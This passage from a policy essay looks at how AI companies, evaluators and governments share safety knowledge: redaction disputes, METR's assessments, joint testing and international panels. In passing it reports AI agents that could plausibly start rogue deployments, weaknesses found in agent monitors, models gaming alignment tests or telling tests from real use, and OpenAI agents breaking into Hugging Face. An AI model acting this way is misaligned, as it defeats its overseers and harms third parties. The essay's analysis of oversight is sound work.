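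The harm from publishing a method also depends on how soon competitors would find it anyway. The best open models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones, so competitors would probably find many of these methods soon, and publishing would give them a head start of months. This may seriously hurt the company that discovered the method while doing little harm to safety, which is a reason to look carefully when a company says it is withholding a method for safety.

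### What would settle it

Researchers could apply each safety method to a fixed model and measure safety and capability before and after. Ouyang and colleagues did something close to this with RLHF. It at first made the model worse on several standard tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax", and they had to change the procedure to recover most of the lost performance. On those tests, RLHF would have looked like a safety method with no benefit to capability, yet it helped to create the most successful AI product of its time. A useful measurement would therefore also have to cover what customers can do with the model and what they would pay for it.

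Someone would also have to find out which published safety findings developers use. Hobbhahn and Chan did this on a tiny scale when they checked with the researchers who wrote the two papers on capabilities. The companies hold the records needed to answer the question properly, and they rarely say where their ideas come from.

A higher test score does not itself harm anyone, so harm has to be measured separately. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift", meaning how much more harm a person can do with an AI system's help. The trial of beginners in the Boston laboratory measured something similar. The same design could test the effect of publishing a result. A company could give an unpublished interpretability result to some of its engineering teams, chosen at random, and see whether they improve a model faster than the others. Before deciding whether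 to publish, it could run the comparison many times with AI agents in place of the engineers.

The number of runs would matter. When Wang and colleagues had results for only seven models, the models that did better at recognising harmless records seemed much more likely to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

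## Shared evaluation: joint tests, outside assessors and what they may publish

A company that ran such an experiment could keep the result to itself, as it can with nearly every test of its AI systems. It owns the model, chooses the test and decides what to announce. Since 2024 governments, rival companies and non-profits have tried to reduce that control by testing models together or having outsiders test them. By late 2026 they were arguing mostly about who has final approval of the written report.

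### What testers can share

Testers can share the software that runs a test, the questions, access to the model, and the results. Software is the easiest to share. In 2024 Britain's AISI released Inspect, its program for running tests, for anyone to download. Two laboratories that use Inspect are less likely to get different scores just because they set up the test differently. A criminal gains almost nothing from the software.

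Giving outside testers access to a model burdens the developer more than sharing test results does. In the simplest arrangement, testers send the model questions over the internet, as any customer would. They learn more if the developer turns off the filters that block dangerous answers, or shows them the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Outsiders who work inside the company can also see how staff use and monitor the model, but they might pass secrets to a rival. Anyone can copy test results at no cost, though the results can embarrass the developer.

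Test questions are the hardest part of an evaluation to share, because any posted online can end up in a model's training data, which makes them a less reliable measure of what the model can do. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can solve 60 percent of questions like these. If it has memorised 30 of the answers, it gets those right plus 60 percent of the other 70, and scores 72. It then looks better than a model that can solve 70 percent but has never seen the test.

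Some test makers put a unique string of characters in every file so that developers can find the test in their training data and delete it, but this works only if developers look for the string. Others keep the questions private. However, if the model runs on the developer's computers, testing it sends the developer the questions, which is why ARC-AGI's makers did not test o3 on their most private questions.

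Funding can also undermine the privacy of test problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only after OpenAI announced o3's record score in December 2024. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set OpenAI had not seen.

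Evaluators can also delay publishing their test questions. LiveBench, a public ranking that started in 2024, regularly replaces its questions and holds back the newest. Outsiders can check the retired questions for mistakes while the current ones remain useful for testing. But scores from different months are based on different questions, so a higher score may only mean that the questions were easier.

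Fresh questions don't help much if the developer has trained the model to do well on that kind of test. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the non-profit evaluator METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. Alignment here means whether a model's aims match what people want from it. Testers who want to find out whether a model is gaming the tests need to know how the company trained it, which they can't learn from any set of questions.

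### Joint tests by government institutes

Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a supplied document. Because the weights were open, each team could run the model without asking Meta for anything. The teams found that small differences in method, and in the techniques for making a model run faster, could change the scores.

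Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. Institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Both people and an AI system graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language, as did the agreement between the human and AI graders. A ministry could use that finding if developers neglect its country's language, and no developer would have had much reason to run the test for it.

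The third exercise, in mid-2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The institutes chose to focus more on how to run such tests properly than on how the models scored.

All this is useful, and it placed almost no burden on developers because the models were already in public use. For the same reason, governments learned little about systems that had not yet been released. The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. In the American tests, o1 solved 45 percent of a set of cybersecurity challenges, against 35 percent for the best earlier model tested. The pre-release tests needed OpenAI's consent, and nothing obliged it to offer its next model.

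### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and on 27 August both published their findings. Each gave the other access with some safeguards relaxed, so that refusals by an outside filter would not interfere with the tests. Neither had to explain how it built its models.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting oversight. It found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. All the models from both companies except o3 flattered users to some degree.

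OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions designed to provoke made-up answers. OpenAI's models refused less often and made more things up. A company that tested only its own models might well not question its own balance between refusing and guessing.

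The results that favour a competitor, such as Anthropic's on o3, are the most credible. The others need more caution, because each company had probably spent months improving its own models on tests like those it used. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before either published its findings, so readers learned mostly about models the companies had already replaced.

### METR's pilot with four companies

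In February and March 2026 METR examined what AI agents could do inside the companies that build them, which the rival companies had not looked at. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report.

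METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

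Some of the evidence came from a METR staff member who, according to METR's *Updates*, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new ones. In October, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. Companies can fix such weaknesses before anyone publishes them, so this is one of the easier kinds of outside testing to agree on.

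No company in the pilot had the right to approve the public report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact information about itself, and METR noted this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could also leave without METR disclosing that it had.

Companies that withdraw quietly can distort the published results a good deal. Suppose assessors examine 100 companies and find a serious problem at 20. If half of those 20 withdraw quietly, readers see 90 reports, 10 of which describe a serious problem. They would conclude that about 11 percent of companies have one, when the true figure is 20 percent.

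METR wrote with unusual frankness that it depends on good relationships with the companies, that it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims if it could not solidly defend them and they mattered little to its assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. One reader commented under the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

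### Who edits the report

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord asks for four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and the signatories did not specify how the outside reviews would work.

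Amodei had said earlier that month that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But in October Reuters, citing two anonymous people who knew of the talks, reported that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation, would take secrets to rivals. Ideas for preventing this included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

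Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

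The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key was only for public models and METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. But banning evaluators from working for two companies at once would make their work much less useful, because an evaluator who has seen only one company's safeguards can't tell whether they are normal. METR's pilot was valuable largely because it covered four companies.

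More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 15 October, within days of the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with roughly the same access as an employee. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

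Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers of access Anthropic was developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, where the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact. METR's six staff members, in the top tier, have company hardware, office space and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. They may publicly question a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it covers.

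That last right puts some pressure on Anthropic, because readers will notice if a respected evaluator keeps objecting. But Anthropic chooses who enters the top tier, and an evaluator in the lowest tier has to please the company to move up.

### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR read private versions of Anthropic's risk reports over a year. METR (2025) reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the danger of sabotage by Claude, and the exchange led both METR and Anthropic to make revisions. METR (2026) did a similar review in March and included an account of the redactions. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey.

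METR then took up the harder question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October it received scores for unreleased models, training data that companies normally guard, and about 15 interviews with staff. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages and on 5 November published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with Anthropic's redactions.

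Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

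METR was confident that growth in computing power used for training did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the recent speed-up. In an informal poll, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very loose evidence. An employee who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

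METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, and said readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power that might slow progress again. METR had said it saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times with new information.

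Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" and worsen the danger METR was worried about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

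Cotra had argued the opposite in September. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, for three reasons. Companies learn about one another's safety practices mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is awkward and legally difficult. Outside scientists need to see the facts to contribute to safety standards. Readers also need to inspect the evidence to tell whether an evaluator was careful or just friendly to the company. She accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible.

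Her first reason applies better to monitoring and alignment training than to the causes of faster progress. Other companies need to copy a good monitor, but the world is probably no safer if they copy a faster way to train models. McCandlish's argument is therefore strongest for the material that METR was studying. But how fast a company is improving is a separate fact from what is making it faster, and readers could learn much more about the speed without being given a roadmap.

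On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, saying that the information was highly sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December and pointing out that the reasons for not publishing the report did not rule out showing it privately to a committee (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne's argument is stronger. Committees do leak, but Anthropic had already shown the material to a non-profit, and its stated objection was to competitors reading it.

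### Pretraining loss as a common yardstick

On 22 November OpenAI published a number that companies usually keep private. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that every developer report how well its base models predict text. A base model has been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, but has not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant.

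To measure this, researchers take text that the model has not trained on. At each position, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, which OpenAI also calls log-perplexity. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. For example, if a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4, or 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

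OpenAI reported its figures on its own internal computer code.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

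Even small differences in loss matter, since a model with a loss of 0.76 typically gives the right token a probability of about 47 percent, compared with 37 percent for GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as the loss falls and that nobody can predict which ones. He would like developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor AI systems better, and then to set further limits one at a time.

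He acknowledged that publishing gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Publishing gave competitors only limited help. A competitor learned how far ahead or behind it was and that a loss of 0.76 is achievable, a hint of the kind David described, but not how to achieve it.

Microsoft followed within days, and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, saying that the result put MAI-2 in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are directly comparable because both companies split text into tokens the same way.

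Other developers would find this harder. Suppose two models predict a passage of 400 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, so the second wrongly looks much worse. Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens gives both models 0.2 per character. Suleyman suggested a measure of this sort, but it would not solve the problem of choosing the text. A developer that trains on more code will do better on OpenAI's test without being better at anything else, and OpenAI could not reasonably give its internal code to every rival.

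Pachocki himself acknowledged another weakness, that the loss does not reflect anything done after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason step by step, and they became far more capable. Anyone relying on a loss limit during those years would have thought that models were barely improving. The loss also has an unknown floor, because some of any text is unpredictable. Progress will seem to slow as models approach that floor, even if each small gain adds more ability than before.

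These objections are good reasons not to rank companies by their loss or base a single legal limit on it yet. They matter much less when one company publishes results for a series of its own models tested on the same text. Such a series can show a change of pace, and OpenAI's shows a steep acceleration in 2026. The company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation. Some of the acceleration might be an accident of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

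Cotra and Mowshowitz called on other companies to publish their figures too. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains Anthropic's equivalent numbers, though he has no inside information. He argues that OpenAI's release shows such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz adds that publishing new figures about the business was legally risky for Anthropic until 14 December, because it had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period".

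### How far to trust a redacted report

METR normally states whether the redacted material affected its conclusions, and its answers have varied a great deal.

| METR's work | What the public could not see | Effect METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5, August 2025 | Parts of a checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, context for an interim report | None |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Internal tests and monitoring, and details of a staff survey | METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave them out |
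| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | Non-public information about OpenAI | Nothing else important to its conclusions |
| Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | A majority of the most informative evidence | Significant, with the gaps listed |

The details about GPT-5 come from Sato, a METR researcher, and those about the February report come from METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the records. They stood by their findings but admitted that they had also worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident.

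Readers can treat a report like the one on GPT-5 almost as a full report. The November assessment needs more care, and its two main claims do not deserve equal confidence. The claim that progress has sped up rests partly on test scores that METR was able to publish, along with the range of estimates, so other people can dispute them. The claim that no obvious bottleneck lies ahead matters more for the future, but the evidence for it is mostly hidden. It is best read as the opinion of well-informed people who had recently changed their minds.

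It also helps to ask who would have preferred a different result. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to soften bad news, so its criticism is more credible than its praise. METR has repeatedly published such criticism. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It is less clear that Anthropic would have preferred a different result on the doubling of speed. That finding contradicted what Anthropic had told the public in August, but a company about to sell shares may not mind if investors think it is improving twice as fast.

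Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up in AI development at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was only just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is only one case, but it is a reason to be cautious about a public report that no outsider has compared with the private version.

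Redactions need not last forever. METR's November assessment concerned models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and rivals will probably match them within months. A training method may stay valuable for longer than the model that first used it, but a score or a growth rate goes out of date quickly. Evaluators could ask for an expiry date on each redaction, as test makers publish old questions after replacing them. Readers would then find out whether the evaluators' judgement had been sound.

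## How rivals could supply shared knowledge

METR and most of the companies it examines work under American law. The American and Chinese governments answer to no common authority, and neither can make the other pay for research or use the results. Yet a dangerous AI system built in either country could harm people in both. How well such rivals can supply knowledge for each other depends partly on how their separate efforts combine, a question the economist Scott Barrett took up in his book *Why Cooperate?*

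### Best effort, weakest link and sum

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, applied Barrett's classification of global public goods to AI. Some goods depend on the best single effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, it saves everyone, and a second attempt adds nothing. Others depend on the weakest link. A disease that survives in one country can spread back to the rest, so eradication depends on the least successful country. A third kind depends on the sum of efforts, as slowing climate change does, because every tonne of carbon adds to warming wherever it is emitted.

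Suppose three countries make efforts of 6, 3 and 1.

| The good depends on | The world gets | If the strongest country adds 1 | If the weakest country adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| The weakest link | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The sum of efforts | 10 | 11 | 11 |

With a best-effort good, the strongest country might as well do the work alone. With a weakest-link good, the two stronger countries waste any effort beyond the third country's level of 1, so they would do better to spend it on helping the third. Every contribution counts only when the good depends on the sum of them, and each country is then tempted to leave the work to the others, which is the usual free-rider problem.

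AI Impacts put the technical problems of AI safety in the best-effort class, where Barrett had put knowledge in general. That is right for a breakthrough, because if one team found a reliable way to detect deception in a model, nobody would need to find it again. But safety research is a best-effort good only once somebody publishes it. A discovery helps only people who learn of it, whereas asteroid defence also protects people who have never heard of it. If the strongest country keeps its results secret, the other two have only their own 3 and 1.

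Other safety research depends more on adding up many contributions. The government institutes that tested models in ten languages needed people who spoke each of them, and every incident report describes a failure that others may not have seen. Poorer countries can contribute much to this work without owning many chips.

Adoption of safeguards is closer to a weakest-link good. When OpenAI's safeguards failed, its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. The organisations that matter here are those running models capable of serious harm, since a careless university with a small model can't do much damage. There are few such organisations today, but their number will grow because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Knowledge about safeguards therefore has to reach well beyond the companies that need it now.

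Barrett described two more kinds of good, mutual restraint and coordination. Mutual restraint depends on countries not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts thought that avoiding a race to build superintelligent AI was a good of this kind, and Pachocki's proposal that developers stop at an agreed pretraining loss would also need mutual restraint. Agreements of this kind are hard to enforce because each country may gain by breaking them. Coordination depends on everyone doing the same thing, such as using the same standards for measuring time. It needs little enforcement because a country that leaves a common standard mainly inconveniences itself. A shared definition of an "AI incident" would be a coordination good.

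### What rivals can safely work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, April 2025) examines the risks a government takes when it works on AI safety with a rival. The joint work might make AI more powerful everywhere, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did. It might help the rival more than the government and so shorten any lead the government has. It might expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, experts who estimate how well AI could attack a power grid need to know how the grid is defended. Finally, the rival might use the work to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

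They judged four areas of research against these risks. Verification covers ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures, for example for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is shared software or computing power, and evaluation is the design and running of tests.

| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Sabotage or misuse |
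|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely when it confirms known facts | Mostly avoidable | Inspectors may see chips and security systems | Hidden backdoors, which open code makes easier to find |
| Protocols | Very little | Very little | Avoidable by choosing the topic | Little, though states push standards that suit them |
| Infrastructure | Possible, since tools have many uses | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misused chips or tampered software |
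| Evaluation | Mostly indirect | Likely if testers share ways to get a model's best performance | Likely in tests of cyberattack or weapons skills | Possible if testers get special access |

Verification and protocols were judged easier because neither requires a rival to learn much that is new. Verification checks an existing claim, and a protocol records what all sides already know. Testers, by contrast, look for techniques that bring out a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' standing instructions.

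The Open Skies Treaty shows how a government can limit what an inspector learns. Member countries let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI treaty might similarly let inspectors confirm the computing power used in a training run without seeing the model.

Bucknall and colleagues compared risks but did not try to measure benefits, so the safest area for cooperation is not necessarily the most useful. Protocols are safe to discuss partly because they transfer so little knowledge, and they protect nobody until people follow them. Verification is riskier, since an inspector in a data centre sees more than what is being inspected. But it is probably more useful, because agreements on restraint and on minimum safeguards tend to fail when countries cannot tell whether others are complying.

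There is a precedent for rivals sharing the technology itself. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. An unauthorised Soviet explosion could have started a war, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had good locks. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. In Barrett's terms, the American designs were the single best effort, and sharing them strengthened the weakest link.

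The precedent fits some AI knowledge well. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a country could share a technique that stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval. But RLHF made models more useful as well as better behaved, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. The American officials also gained from sharing lock technology even if the Soviet Union gave nothing back, but a government that gave a rival a better training method would not.

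Some people want rivals to go further and build a laboratory together. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They warned that companies might not let the project use their models, and that it might take safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. Joint projects can also be slow. ITER, a fusion reactor that several rival powers are funding, is nine years behind schedule, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

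If only the best single effort in safety research counted, the joint laboratory would have to outdo the best company to be worth building, which would be hard without that company's unreleased models. The laboratory is easier to justify for work where each country's contribution adds to the total, such as tests in neglected languages, or for verification, where each side will trust a method more if its own experts helped to build it.

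American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American papers on AI safety, though most of these papers have no foreign author. The two governments have cooperated less, but in November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

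### Four attempts to agree on the science

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. Their third meeting, in Venice, produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (8 September 2024).

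Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the scientists' three recommendations. They wanted states to create an international body to make sure each country adopts minimum precautions, such as registering advanced models. They wanted developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross agreed red lines, such as copying themselves or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They also wanted independent funds for research on safety and verification, eventually equal to a third of spending on AI research and development.

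In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai and called for cooperation against misaligned AI, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The group focuses on extreme risks rather than everyday harms such as biased decisions, and its statements are not binding.

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research problems that more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments drew up on 26 April 2025 (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025). The first version represented experts from 11 countries (*Strengthening global AI Safety*). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* appeared in July 2026 with contributors from 13 countries (Kavli Meetings, *Kavli Affiliate*, 2026), and gives more attention to AI agents and to how well society could withstand AI's failures.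 The list covers technical questions, such as how to check that a system works as specified, and does not settle what governments should require. This makes it easier for people from rival countries to sign, because they can agree that a problem needs solving without agreeing on a law.

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts guided the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the European Union and the UN, nominated its advisory panel. The second edition is narrower than the first. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It also makes no specific policy recommendations.

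An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. The report noted that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. It also noted that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes tests before release less reliable.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers the widest range of subjects. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 with the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write an annual report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities and risks. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the panel may not cover military AI. The panel relies on existing UN resources and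 voluntary donations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, warning above all that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities. Its next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel's latest publication, on 21 September, was a shorter brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that humans may not reliably keep control of more capable agents, though the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. It thought a local failure could spread across national borders, which is the reason to treat adoption as a weakest-link good.

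Agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it looks because the people behind them overlap. Bengio helped to lead the Singapore Consensus, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and took part in Venice. Using the same people helps to keep terms consistent, but four separate groups would have been more likely to catch one another's mistakes.

The two reports also summarise other people's research. The UN panel could study the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI, METR and others had published a lot about it, but it has no power to obtain the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. Summaries can help every government at once, but they cannot make up for experiments that nobody has run or results that a company has kept secret.

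### The American vote against the panel

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. An American diplomat, quoted by the Inquirer, said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

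The objection is a poor fit for the panel, whose members can only describe the evidence. It applies better to an international institution that might come next. On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted the call to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. It would have some of the authority that the American government refuses to give up.

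The United States has also withdrawn from shared science that has no such authority. It and China both took part in the interim *International AI Safety Report* in 2024. But the United States is not on the list of countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report. American researchers still wrote much of it, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. The UN panel has two American and two Chinese members.

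American officials can still read everything these groups publish. Their absence hurts the other participants more, because it makes the panel less likely to see what American companies know or to persuade them to act on its findings. The White House has relied instead on its voluntary accord with six companies.

China voted for the panel and asked its members to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop their own skills and equipment, as a core issue. China risks little with this position, since the panel can't inspect Chinese laboratories either, and it appeals to the many developing countries that want such help. Other governments had doubts about particular members. Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian nominee had ties to the state.

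In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, compared the design of the UN's AI panel with that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments review the climate panel's drafts and approve its summaries, which gives them a stake in the conclusions, but each cycle takes six to seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and no government approves its findings. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a modest role, but richer countries opposed this. Oweke also noted that four of the AI panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments had particularly wanted to protect the panel from the industry's influence.

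Annual reports that governments do not edit are probably the better choice for a technology that changes this fast, though a government can more easily ignore a finding it never approved.

### Who has the duty to make AI safe

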